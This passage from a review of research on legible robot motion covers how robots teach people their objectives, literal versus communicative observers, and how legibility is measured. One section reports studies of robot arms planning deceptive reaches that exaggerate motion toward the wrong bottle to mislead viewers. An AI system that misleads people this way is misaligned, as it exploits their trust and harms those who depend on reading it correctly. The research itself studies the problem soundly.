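The robot also has to know what the person has got wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues stress that an explanation depends on the mental state of the person receiving it. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. If the robot wrongly assumes that the observer knows about the screw holes, it will fetch the seat without mentioning them and calculate that its goal is clear.

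## When people generalise from behaviour in a different way

In the examples so far, a person has had to work out what a robot is doing at that moment. A passenger in a self-driving car also wants to know what it will do in new traffic situations, such as whether it will change lanes by speeding up and cutting in ahead of another car or by braking and merging behind it. A passenger who knows how the car trades off safety against speed can predict this without waiting for a signal.

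*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed a training phase in which the robot teaches people this trade-off by example. The robot behaves as it always would, without exaggeration, and chooses only the situations in which people see it. To choose well, it needs a model of how people generalise from a few examples to everything else it might do. Huang and colleagues modelled people as doing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. Robots already used IRL to learn what people want, but here the person is learning the robot's objective.

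### Situations that reveal an objective

The robot in this work is a simulated car. Its objective is a weighted sum of five quantities: how close it gets to another car, how hard it accelerates, how much its speed differs from its initial speed, how much it turns and how far it is from its goal. The modelled person knows these five quantities matter but not how much weight the car gives each.

People can learn little about the weights from most situations. On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in their lane at the speed limit. The two cars behave differently only when they have to give up one thing for another.

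The method is easier to follow with a simpler robot. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), a delivery robot crosses a grid with some muddy squares. It loses 1 point for each step and 3 points for crossing a patch of mud. Suppose a person thinks the mud penalty is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 points. If the robot takes two extra steps to go round a patch, the person can rule out 1, because the robot would then have gone straight through. If it goes straight through when going round would take four extra steps, they can rule out 5. That leaves the correct penalty of 3, which the person could not have worked out from even a hundred examples on dry ground.

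Huang and colleagues' robot finds such situations by calculation. It applies Bayes' rule as the legibility formula does, but to objectives instead of destinations:

P(objective | examples) ∝ P(objective) × P(path 1 | objective) × P(path 2 | objective) × …

The robot finds the situation that would most raise the probability the modelled person assigns to the robot's true objective, adds it to the lesson and repeats the search. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no other example would help. The driving simulator had 21,216 situations to choose from, each with three lanes and one other car.

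### How finely people judge a path

The formula requires a value for P(path | objective), the probability the person assigns to a robot with a given objective taking a given path. An exact learner sets this to 1 if the path is the best possible one for that objective and to 0 otherwise, so each example rules out every objective for which another path would have been even slightly better.

A computer can reason like this, but a person watching a car can't tell a perfect lane change from one that is marginally worse. Huang and colleagues therefore defined approximate learners, who compare the path they saw with the path that each objective would have produced. They relaxed exact inference in two ways:

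- A deterministic learner strikes out an objective only if the distance d between the two paths is greater than a tolerance τ.
- A probabilistic learner never strikes anything out, but makes an objective less probable in proportion to exp(−λd).

The mud example shows what this changes. For a given objective, let d be the extra cost of the robot's path compared with the best path. In the two examples above, d is only 1 for each wrong objective. The robot could also use starker examples, with two patches of mud in a row. It would go round them when the detour takes four extra steps and straight through when it takes eight, and d would be 2 for each wrong objective.

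| Learner | Posterior for the true cost of mud after the two mild examples | After the two stark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deterministic, τ = 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Probabilistic, λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

A robot that assumes an exact learner has no reason to prefer the stark examples to the mild ones. If the person ignores differences of a single step, they learn nothing from the mild examples, but the robot still calculates that they have understood perfectly. Assuming that an exact learner ignores small differences does no harm here, because an exact learner understands the stark examples too.

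People might also measure the distance between paths in other ways. Huang and colleagues tried three:

- With the reward distance, used in the table, two paths are close if they serve the objective about equally well, even if they look different.
- With the Euclidean distance, they are close if the car is in nearly the same place at each moment.
- With the strategy distance, they are the same if they follow the same general plan, such as merging behind the other car, and infinitely far apart otherwise.

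Combining these with the two kinds of learner gives six models, but only five are distinct, because a distance that is always either zero or infinity has the same effect on both kinds. The probabilistic model with reward distance has the same mathematical form as the maximum-entropy assumption behind Dragan's legibility formula.

Huang and colleagues set the values of τ and λ without fitting them to people. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two, so for each model they chose the value that made the robot show the largest number of different examples.

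### Teaching one learner as if it were another

Before recruiting participants, Huang and colleagues used simulations to measure what happens when the robot's model of the learner is wrong. They generated a set of examples for each of their learner models, including the exact one, and added a random set. They then gave every set to every kind of simulated learner and calculated the probability each learner assigned to the car's true objective. Researchers can't observe that probability in real people, so the simulations measure observer-model error unusually directly.

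Each learner did best with the examples chosen for it, as the method is designed to ensure. The exact learner found the true objective from every set, even the random one, from which the approximate learners learned very little. For the exact learner, the robot had chosen a single example, in which every candidate objective would have produced at least a slightly different path.

The sets chosen for Euclidean learners also worked well for all the other learners, so a robot that is unsure how its observers reason can reasonably assume that they compare paths by eye. Huang and colleagues also took the exact learner's success as a sign that it is a poor model of people, because people's understanding surely depends on which examples they see.

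### What people learned about the car

Huang and colleagues then recruited 191 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 161 who could correctly name the car's two possible goals afterwards. Each person saw the examples chosen for one of the six distinct models, five approximate and one exact. In each of six new traffic situations, they then picked which of four paths matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the choice was wrong.

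The examples chosen for the deterministic Euclidean learner worked best, significantly better than the single example chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). Examples chosen for most of the other approximate learners did little better than the exact learner's. Of the three distance measures, the reward distance, which the legibility formula also uses, did worst, though the effect of distance was only marginal (p = 0.07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people consider an objective possible if it would have produced a path that looks similar to the one they saw, even if the path they saw doesn't serve that objective well.

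The result for the best model deserves some caution, because Huang and colleagues picked that model for scoring highest of the five and then compared it with exact inference. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. The other models' weak results are also hard to interpret, since they may reflect a bad guess for τ or λ rather than a bad account of how people reason.

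Across the conditions, the number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03), so having only one example probably doesn't explain the poor result of the exact learner's lesson.

A further 33 people, of whom 28 passed the check, saw eight random situations instead, as if they had ridden in the car for a while. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets and used one of medium informativeness, so that the result wouldn't depend on a lucky or unlucky draw. Teaching based on the best approximate model did better than the random examples, but not significantly (p = 0.23). Teaching based on exact inference seemed to do worse than the random examples, possibly because it chose examples for the wrong kind of learner.

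### The manoeuvre people had not seen

Huang and colleagues found a pattern in people's mistakes that none of their models had predicted. The informative traffic situations came in three kinds, each with two possible strategies for the car. When merging, for example, it could go in front of the other car or behind it. People did well on a test if they had seen the car use the same strategy as in the test in that kind of situation. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither.

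A passenger who has watched the car merge behind another car apparently concludes that it always merges behind. An IRL learner would not conclude this, because the same weights can make it best to merge behind a fast car and in front of a slow one. In the mud example, a person who had seen only the detour would expect the robot to walk round every puddle, however far it had to go.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each test. If people had seen the tested strategy, the count was the number of times they had seen it. Otherwise, it was minus the number of times they had seen the opposite strategy. The count correlated with people's scores at 0.83. Huang and colleagues devised the count after looking at those scores, so the correlation probably overstates how well it predicts scores in general. They then tested the idea with new participants.

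The repaired method adds coverage. The robot chooses examples as before until no further example would noticeably raise the modelled posterior, then adds the most informative example of each strategy it has not yet shown. Fifty-three people saw lessons with coverage, which either used the best approximate model or showed one randomly chosen situation per strategy.

The model with coverage scored highest and significantly beat the original random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples with coverage did not (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that both the model and the coverage are useful. However, these results are weak evidence for the model because they do not show that the two lessons with coverage differed from each other. The overall effect of coverage is also uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.07 does not match the F statistic printed beside it, 1.82, which would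 give about 0.18.

In the mud example, coverage and IRL recommend the same two examples, a detour and a crossing. Their recommendations differ when a single situation reveals all the weights to an exact learner, as one did in the driving simulator. In the robot's model, more examples then add nothing, but they help people a great deal. To explain this, Huang and colleagues suggest that people may learn what the car does without inferring why, consider quantities that the model leaves out, or guess the strategy before the details. A communicative reader could also take a manoeuvre's absence from the lesson as a sign that the car never does it.

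### People who copy

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested whether people learn what an agent does without inferring why. A person might recall the most similar situation they have seen and expect the agent to do the same thing. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning. A robot teaching someone who learns this way should show typical cases from across the range of situations it faces, rather than the revealing trade-offs that would help an IRL learner.

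Lage and colleagues wrote a program for each way of learning. The IRL program infers what the agent values and then plans as the agent would. The imitation program predicts an action from the actions in similar situations, without representing a goal. They also wrote a method for choosing examples to suit each program.

They used two tasks with both programs and people. In the gridworld, an agent moves over coloured tiles that are worth different amounts to it. In the HIV task, a simulated doctor looks at six blood values and decides which of two drugs to give, if any. They used a third task, the game Pac-Man, only with the programs.

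The programs usually predicted the agent much better from examples chosen for their own way of learning. In Pac-Man, however, the IRL program did about as well with examples chosen for imitators.

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people through Mechanical Turk. Each saw one set of examples for one task and predicted the agent's action in nine new situations.

| Share of correct predictions | HIV task | Gridworld |
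|---|---|---|
| Imitation program, matching examples | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| IRL program, matching examples | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Either program, examples meant for the other | 0.33 | 0.11–0.22 |
| People, examples meant for imitators | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| People, examples meant for IRL learners | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The programs' figures overstate how much harm a mismatch usually does, because Lage and colleagues chose examples and test situations that showed the harm clearly. One of the mismatched pairs still reached 0.76 over all the unseen situations in the HIV task.

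In the HIV task, the examples for imitators helped people significantly more. Seventy-eight per cent of people described deciding by some form of imitation, such as looking for the patient with the most similar blood test, and only one person described anything like IRL. To plan as the agent does, they would have needed to know how each drug affects six blood values.

The two sets of examples also differed in format. The imitation set showed 12 separate patients, while the IRL set showed short sequences of three states each. People looking for a similar case may have had more variety to choose from in the imitation set, so the gain may not come entirely from the match with how they reason.

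In the gridworld, the choice of examples made no difference. Of the participants, 27% described something like IRL, 15% described imitation, and the rest were too vague to classify. The 20 people who described IRL did equally well with both sets of examples, although the IRL program had predicted everything correctly from one set and almost nothing from the other. A mixture of learners, with each set suiting some people and not others, therefore does not seem to explain the result. The HIV task had only one IRL learner. The study supports matching examples to imitators in one task, but gives no evidence that IRL examples help people who reason by IRL.

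In the gridworld, how people reasoned affected their accuracy more than the examples did. Those who described IRL got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation.

The programs may have predicted people so badly partly because people attended to other features of the task. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it was guided only by the colour of the tiles. In the HIV task, some compared the shapes of the bar charts. A robot's model can therefore correctly identify that a person is using IRL, or imitation, and still be wrong about which features the person considers relevant.

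### Finding out what the learner believes

Later work mostly kept the IRL assumption but tried to model the learner more realistically. In 2022, Lee and colleagues started with the alternatives that people compare the robot's path with. In standard IRL, these are paths that change one action and are optimal from then on. In the mud example, such a path might step around one patch only to go through the mud later, which no consistent objective would produce. Lee and colleagues instead sampled objectives that the person might believe in and worked out what each would lead the person to expect. The robot then showed whatever contradicted those expectations most. They also criticised Huang and colleagues for sampling the person's possible beliefs only once, at the start.

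The more realistic model had mixed results in a test with 216 people. On hard tests, people taught with it predicted the robot's path correctly 44% of the time, compared with 37% for people taught with the standard alternatives. On easy tests, they did worse, scoring 83% compared with 90%. Over all the tests, there was no significant difference, and people found the new lessons more demanding. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first examples were too far from what people expected.

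In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), the robot checks its model of the person during the lesson by asking them to predict its path in a new situation. It uses wrong answers to infer what they have misunderstood. An exact learner model can't account for such an answer, because it has already ruled out the belief behind it. Lee and colleagues therefore represent the person's possible beliefs as a large set of weighted guesses, which the robot updates after each example and answer.

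This was tested with 206 people in two grid tasks. The measure was regret, which is how much worse a person's predicted path would score than the robot's actual one. Regret averaged 0.24 with the full method, 43% lower than the 0.42 with examples fixed in advance. The full method's advantage came mainly from the harder task.

A better observer model is one possible reason. Another is the testing itself, since people learn by answering questions and seeing the correct answers. Lee and colleagues designed the lessons with this in mind. A group that got tests and corrections but no extra teaching had a regret of 0.29, which did not differ significantly from that of either of the other groups.

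Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, dropped the assumption that people infer weights. Their program has a list of complete policies (rules for what the robot does in every situation) and uses quizzes to estimate which one a person thinks the robot follows. In a study with 33 people, they described the robot's aim to each participant and checked whether the program could recover it from the quiz answers. In a rescue task, the program found the right policy for 12 people and a nearly identical one for another seven. In a navigation task, it found the right policy for only two and the most similar one for 12.

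It is hard to say how many of these were errors. In the navigation task, only about half of people's answers matched the description they had read, so some people may really have believed something else. In a second study, with 30 students, those who saw examples tailored to their quiz answers scored higher on questions about the robot than those who saw untailored ones.

### Recent evidence on how people reason

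The IRL assumption is still common. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) again chooses examples by estimating what a user would believe about the agent's rewards. Narayan's *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025) provides some newer evidence for the assumption.

Narayan taught 39 people about two grid robots, using the lesson plan from Lee and colleagues' 2024 study. One group only predicted the robots' paths, another also explained their predictions, and a third had to find and correct mistakes in paths the robots would not take. The teaching methods did not differ significantly on any measure. The 25 people in the last two groups wrote 363 explanations, which two coders sorted by type of reasoning. Fifteen people mostly wrote about costs and trade-offs, as an IRL learner would, and only two mostly referred back to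 earlier examples. The rest mainly restated the task, said how confident or confused they were, or did not fit any category.

The IRL-style learners also predicted the robot better than most of the others, which agrees with the 2019 gridworld result. Narayan takes this as support for modelling people with IRL. The support is weak because there were only two imitators to compare them with, and the lesson plan had been designed for IRL learners. People who wrote about trade-offs may also simply have tried harder. None of these later studies repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison of exact and approximate learners, so the case for the Euclidean model still rests on the driving experiment.

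Teaching methods based on IRL generally assume that the robot already behaves as well as its objective allows. A robot that is still learning does not, and people seem to take this into account. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake. They then collected 816 written answers from 34 people who watched two simulated robots learn, one to clean a room without breaking the furniture and the other to push a box of medicine across a table.

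The answers covered the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. Hilpert and colleagues had asked about these four things, so people were likely to mention them, but the same themes had come up in the interviews, where the questions were more open. Some people also attributed goals to the robot that it did not have. In the interviews, one inferred that the program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. An IRL model of that person would have to include safety among the robot's possible goals, and a designer who looked only at the robot's actual reward would leave it out.

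People also attributed the robot's mistakes to what it did not know yet. An IRL learner that sees the cleaning robot break a vase infers that the robot gives vases little weight. But early in the training, many of Hilpert and colleagues' observers said that the robot lacked knowledge or was still finding out about the room. Such remarks had almost disappeared by the last video.

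## Whether people read the movement as a message

The bottle formula assumes a literal reader, but a person who realises that the robot is swinging its hand for their benefit may become a communicative reader, who asks why the robot chose this movement and what it would have done if it had wanted the other bottle.

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) notes that methods for legible and expressive motion often implicitly assume that people will infer a robot's future motion from its current path.

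### Actors and readers who anticipate each other

People ask such questions in conversation all the time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, give the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. This would be true even if they had eaten all of it, but the listener concludes that there is some left, because otherwise the friend would have said "all". Ho and colleagues argue that people can interpret actions in the same way. They describe a ladder of actors and readers, in which each one responds to the one before:

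- The plain actor, H0, pursues its goal without considering who is watching.
- The literal reader, R0, assumes that the actor is H0.
- The informative actor, H1, chooses movements from which R0 will infer the right goal. A legible robot is an actor of this kind.
- The communicative reader, R1, assumes that the actor is H1.

R1 can also learn from what the actor did not do. If a robot reaching for the left bottle always swings left when someone is watching, a straight reach suggests to R1 that the robot is going for the right bottle, but R0 would learn nothing from it.

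The ladder can continue with an actor H2 who anticipates R1, and so on, but predicting what observers will think does not always require it. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) avoided it by treating a person and their robot assistant as a single agent with one plan. Their model's guesses about the team's goal correlated at 0.96 with those of people who watched the team and read its instructions.

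### Which wrong assumption does more harm

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a reader is wrong about the actor. In their paper, the actor is a person (H) and the reader is a robot (R).

In the paper's example, a person walks to a goal and the robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a plain actor is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while an informative actor always takes the grass. If the robot sees the person take the pavement and started with equal priors, R0, which assumes a plain actor, gives a probability of 2/3 that the grass is forbidden, and R1, which assumes an informative actor, is certain of it. R1 is overconfident if the person was a plain actor who happened to choose the pavement, whereas R0 is only less sure than it could be if the person was informative.

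Milli and Dragan proved that a similar asymmetry holds in every game in which actor and reader share the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when actor H meets reader R. Then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof uses the idea of a best response, which is a strategy that earns at least as much against a given partner as any other would. It has three steps:

- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
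- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

H1 doesn't have to be a best response to R0. Milli and Dragan require only an "improving" response, since a person is unlikely to find the most informative action every time. (Their definition demands this improvement for levels above 0, but the proof needs it at level 0 as well.)

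An observer who takes actions literally when the actor is trying to communicate never does worse than an observer who reads messages into actions when the actor isn't. If a robot doesn't know which kind of person it is watching, taking their actions literally is safer.

### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested this on demonstrations that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, had collected from 60 people. Each person crossed a grid of tiles in three colours to reach a goal worth ten points. Each colour was either safe or took away two points per step, and everyone knew which colours were safe. Some people only collected points for themselves, while the others also knew that a partner would watch their route and apply what they had learned on a new grid. The teachers tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles.

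Milli and Dragan then had two robot programs, one literal and one communicative, guess from each route which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the communicative program did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal program did with people who were. With people who were teaching, the communicative program also did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. In theory it should have done at least as well, and it did do better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

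Part of the reason may be that some of the teachers did not really teach. The informative model described only 70% of them better than the plain model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of teachers, the communicative program's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal program's hardly changed. The communicative program would still have been ahead of the literal one, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

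Giving the communicative program a more accurate model of the teachers did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. In their numerical example, retold here with bottles, a robot reaches for the left bottle three times, swinging left twice and going straight once. It reaches for the right bottle six times, going straight twice and swinging right four times. One model matches all these proportions, and another wrongly predicts that a hand bound for the right bottle will go straight two times out of three.

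If both models treat the bottles as equally likely beforehand, the accurate one gives each bottle 1/2 after a straight reach. The inaccurate one gives the right bottle 2/3, which is the correct figure, because its error makes up for the wrong prior. (The paper misprints the inaccurate model's overall score as 8/81, which would contradict the claim. The correct value, 4/27, beats the accurate model's 1/8.)

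### When the robot is the actor

A legible robot has the opposite problem, because it is the actor and does not know what kind of reader is watching. Milli and Dragan do not cover this case, but it can be derived by exchanging the roles in their proof. The robot can assume a literal reader and behave as H1, or assume a communicative reader and behave as H2, the best response to R1. The payoffs are then ranked as follows:

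U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H2, R0)

- U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H1, R1), because H2 is the best response to R1.
- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H2, R0), because H1 is the best response to R0.

A robot that assumes a literal reader expects U(H1, R0), and it does at least that well if the person turns out to be a communicative reader. If the robot assumes a communicative reader but the person reads literally, it does no better than H1 would have done and may do much worse.

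The two-bottle example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be reaching for either bottle, and the person has to guess which one halfway through the reach so that they can take the other. The robot and the person each score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Swinging the hand in either direction lowers both scores by 0.1 because it takes longer. The hand can always swing left, but in one reach out of ten a stiff joint stops it from swinging right, and the person can't tell when this happens.

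H0 always reaches straight, so R0 has to pick a bottle at random after a straight reach. H0 never swings, so the definition doesn't specify how R0 interprets a swing. Suppose R0 chooses the bottle on the side of the swing, in line with the bottle formula.

H1 then swings toward its bottle whenever it can. It reaches straight only if it wants the right bottle and the joint is stiff, so R1 infers from a straight reach that H1 wants the right bottle. H2 uses this inference by always reaching straight when it wants the right bottle, which saves the effort of swinging.

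| Robot | Payoff with literal reader R0 | Payoff with communicative reader R1 |
|---|---|---|
| H1, assumes R0 | 0.880 | 0.905 |
| H2, assumes R1 | 0.700 | 0.950 |

The robot gains 0.045 if it correctly assumes that the person reads its movements as a message, and loses 0.18 if that assumption is wrong. It should therefore make the assumption only if it is more than 80% sure.

### When a movement looks like a message

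People are more likely to see a message in an inefficient movement when they see no practical reason for it. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed people a moving dot that represented someone walking and asked them to rate whether the walker was trying to communicate with an observer above. Ratings rose as the path departed further from the shortest one (r = 0.80) and when the walker repeated a movement. But when barriers gave the walker a practical reason for the same detours, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7.

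People found paths that wandered but kept heading toward one area less communicative than Royka and colleagues' model predicted, probably because the walker still seemed to be going somewhere. A hand that swings moderately toward a bottle also seems to be going somewhere, so many people may see an ordinary reach rather than a message, especially if the hand might be avoiding a jug.

Gong, Jiang and colleagues found in *Communicating through Acting* that a recognisable purpose can also make a movement look more like a message. Thirty students watched short clips of a woman making everyday hand movements, such as twisting a puzzle cube. They rated the movements most communicative when the object lay untouched on the table (5.3 out of 7), less so when she held it (4.2), and least when there was no object (3.9). When the object was on the table, the students could usually tell what the movement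 was for, but could also see that it achieved nothing. By this standard, a robot hand that hovers over a bottle without taking it should look more like a message than one that swings wide and then grasps the bottle.

People can signal their goal without taking a detour. In *Guiding Inference* by Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023), 80 people moved through grids to collect one of three fruits, and 94% of their paths were as short as possible. Those asked to make their goal obvious chose short paths that revealed it sooner. When 41 other people judged which paths were signals, their ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often each path had come from someone who was signalling. The raters had been told that some players were signalling, and Royka and colleagues leave open whether people would notice this unprompted.

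People may not learn much more from an action when they know it is meant to inform them. Ho and colleagues tested this in 2020 by telling some observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them something and telling others nothing. In a task with coloured tiles, being told this multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.14, while watching someone who really had been trying to teach multiplied them by 1.5. In another task, with 320 observers, being told made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that this task left little room for improvement because it had only two possible answers.

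Context can matter more for children. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult placed a wooden block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. They tried harder to pick up paper clips with these blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had not addressed them.

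A robot could give a similar cue by looking at the person before it moves. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* reports that gaze and pointing were enough for listeners to draw inferences like the one about the pizza. Listeners did not draw them when the speaker's movements were not part of an intentional attempt to communicate. Similarly, a person who thinks a stiff joint caused the robot's swing has no reason to look for a message in it.

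### Where the guarantee stops

The role-swapped ranking assumes the communicative reader does at least as well with H1 as the literal reader. A real person who recognises the swing as a message may still misunderstand it, for example by thinking the robot is offering them the bottle on the right. They might also look for the message in something the robot did not intend as a signal, such as its timing. In *Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions*, people used changes in speed alone to infer targets they could not see.

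The ranking also depends on H1 being an exact best response to R0. If the robot's planner finds only a fairly good path, a robot that planned for R1 could happen to suit a literal reader better. Real readers also infer only approximately.

The choice of payoff also matters. Milli and Dragan's payoff is how often the robot guesses correctly, while the legibility score averages the posterior probability of the true goal, which can reward overconfidence. If the grass example used that average as its payoff, a plain actor would score 0.75 with R1 and 0.67 with R0, which would reverse the last step of Milli and Dragan's ranking.

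Finally, the actor and the reader have to want the same thing, and the reader must not suspect otherwise. If their payoffs are opposed, a movement that is better for the actor is worse for the reader, so the proof no longer works.

### When the person suspects a trick

A robot can use the bottle formula to mislead people by choosing the path that keeps the posterior probability of its true goal as low as possible. Dragan notes that with two bottles, this amounts to minimising legibility. The hand exaggerates its motion toward the wrong bottle, then turns to the intended one late in the reach.

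Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, found that such paths misled viewers significantly more than direct ones, for both a dot on a screen and a robot arm. Viewers fooled by the arm reasoned about efficiency, as the formula assumes. One wrote that the arm's first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle".

The deception became less effective with repetition. In a six-round test with usable data from 51 participants, the exaggerated path deceived everyone who saw it in the first round. By the last round, it deceived significantly fewer people than a path that kept both goals equally likely. If a robot always signals the wrong one of two goals, people can guess correctly by choosing the other. A robot that mixed deceptive and legible paths misled people most often overall.

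Suspicion can also make a person misread an honest robot. Suppose an honest robot always swings toward its bottle and a deceptive one always swings away from it. If a person thinks the robot is deceptive with probability d, then after a swing to the right they should assign the right-hand bottle a posterior probability of 1 − d. When d is greater than one half, the swing is evidence for the left-hand bottle. An honest robot that assumes the person reads its motion literally then does worse than it expects, which could not happen under the role-swapped ranking.

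People cannot always tell from a movement whether the robot meant to deceive them. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to snatch the bottle the robot was reaching for. After two direct practice reaches, the robot made a deceptive one. Seven players thought the deception was intentional and five did not. Three of those five thought the arm had to move that way. The players' average trust in the robot fell.

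An honest robot can also seem deceptive if its model of how people infer its goal is wrong. For example, it may swing a large arm right to show that it is reaching right, but a person who expects the arm to swing right before reaching left may infer the wrong goal and feel tricked. The robot is still trying to raise the probability that the person assigns to its true goal, whereas a deceptive robot tries to lower it. A more accurate observer model would help either robot achieve its aim.

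Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can plan deceptive motion can also measure how deceptive its ordinary motion is, and so avoid deceiving people by accident. However, it measures this with its own observer model, so it will miss deception caused by errors in that model.

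## How legibility is measured, and whether it helps people work with robots

Neither a robot nor the people testing it can find a mistake in its observer model by consulting that model. The swing to the right has a legibility score of 0.65 and the straight reach has a score of 0.58, but a designer can't use these scores to confirm that the swing is clearer to people. The scores would be the same even if the person watching expected a large arm to swing right before reaching left, and the swing would mislead that person.

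### Why a legibility score is not a test

The swing was bound to score higher. Let p* be the path that a planner finds by maximising legibility under an observer model M. For every other path p that the planner considered,

Legibility(p*, M) ≥ Legibility(p, M)

This is true of any M, no matter how little it resembles a person. If the swing had scored lower than the straight reach, the designer would have learned that the planner was bad at finding paths, but nothing about people.

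The designer could also score the path with a second observer model to check whether its legibility depends on the first. MacNally and colleagues found such a dependence when they tested their planner with an observer program that differed from the planner's observer model. This test can't determine which model is closer to how people infer a robot's goal.

*Through the Clutter*, by Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, lists four methods for generating legible motion that their developers tested without a user study, mostly by calculating scores. Such a test can show that a new planner does what an older one did, perhaps faster. If both use the same formula, the new planner also has the same errors.

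### Stopping a video or answering at a set time

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their paths with people, who stopped a video when they felt sure of the goal. Legibility scores from such tests usually combine how early people answer with whether they are right, as in the score Kebüde and colleagues used.

This score can be the same for a path that misleads some people as for one that only makes them wait, though the difference would matter to someone with a hand near the robot's. Suppose viewers of one path stop the video after 40% and are right three times out of four. With each wrong guess counted as 1, their average score is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55. Viewers of another path who wait until 55% and are always right also score 0.55.

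How soon people stop also depends on how sure they want to be. Kebüde and colleagues promised a gift card to one of the three highest scorers, which encouraged quick guesses. Someone penalized for each mistake would probably wait longer on the same path.

If the experimenter stops the video instead, people can't wait, but the result depends on the moment chosen. On the grid, an observer who suspects that the robot wants neither bottle at first learns more from the very wide swing than from the straight reach, but much less by the halfway point. Asking at several points would reveal this, although people may stick to an answer they have already given. A confidence rating helps separate firm answers from lucky guesses, since a blind guess between two bottles is right half the time.

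In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues tracked people's guesses continuously. Thirty participants sat facing a real robot across a row of 15 cups and turned a pointer toward the cup they thought it was reaching for. The measure was when the pointer last entered the correct zone, so an early guess didn't count if the person then changed their mind. However, the pointer didn't show how sure participants were, and they had nothing to do but follow the robot's hand.

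### Ten scores for the same movements

In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) object to another common practice, in which developers compare one path from their own method with one path from another method. Comparing ten methods this way would take 45 experiments, and each would judge a method by a single path.

They instead designed a set of movements by hand, without using any of the methods, and measured how often people guessed each movement's goal. They then calculated how well the scores from ten methods predicted those guesses. This avoids the circularity, because a movement can score well and still confuse people.

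In the first test, a robot arm made eight different reaches toward one of three objects. The 640 participants each saw one reach, in videos that stopped after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the movement. Most of the scores correlated only moderately with people's accuracy, at around 0.5. The highest correlation came from a method whose calculation requires collecting people's guesses, so using it takes as much work as running the experiment itself.

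Some correlations were negative. These came from scores that penalized long paths and were designed for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards. Videos that showed more of a reach also showed a longer path, so the penalty grew as people's guesses improved.

This explanation also makes the positive correlations less impressive. People guess better as the hand approaches an object, so any number that rises during a reach will predict their accuracy fairly well. But that number may still be useless to a planner, which has to choose between two reaches at the same stage.

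In the second test, 102 people watched videos of two simulated reaches from one of three angles, and every video stopped halfway. The angle affected how often people guessed the goal correctly, but most of the scores don't account for it. Dragan's score correlated negatively with people's accuracy because it rated the straighter reach as clearer, while people guessed better with the other one.

This is weak evidence against Dragan's formula. The score has the same value from every angle, so the negative correlation means only that the formula ranked one pair of reaches in the wrong order. Wallkotter and colleagues also classify the score as one where lower is better, although their own version of the formula gives clearer paths a higher value. If they used that classification in the analysis, the sign of the correlation could be wrong.

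They used the settings from the original papers and suggest that tuning might have improved the results. They list Dragan's score as having no settings, but its units of cost act as a setting.

Of the methods that did not need people's guesses, the one that scores the hand's direction of movement relative to the goal was best overall. This fits Taylor and colleagues' finding that people mentioned the restaurant robot's direction more often than its distance from the tables.

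### Straight paths that were just as clear

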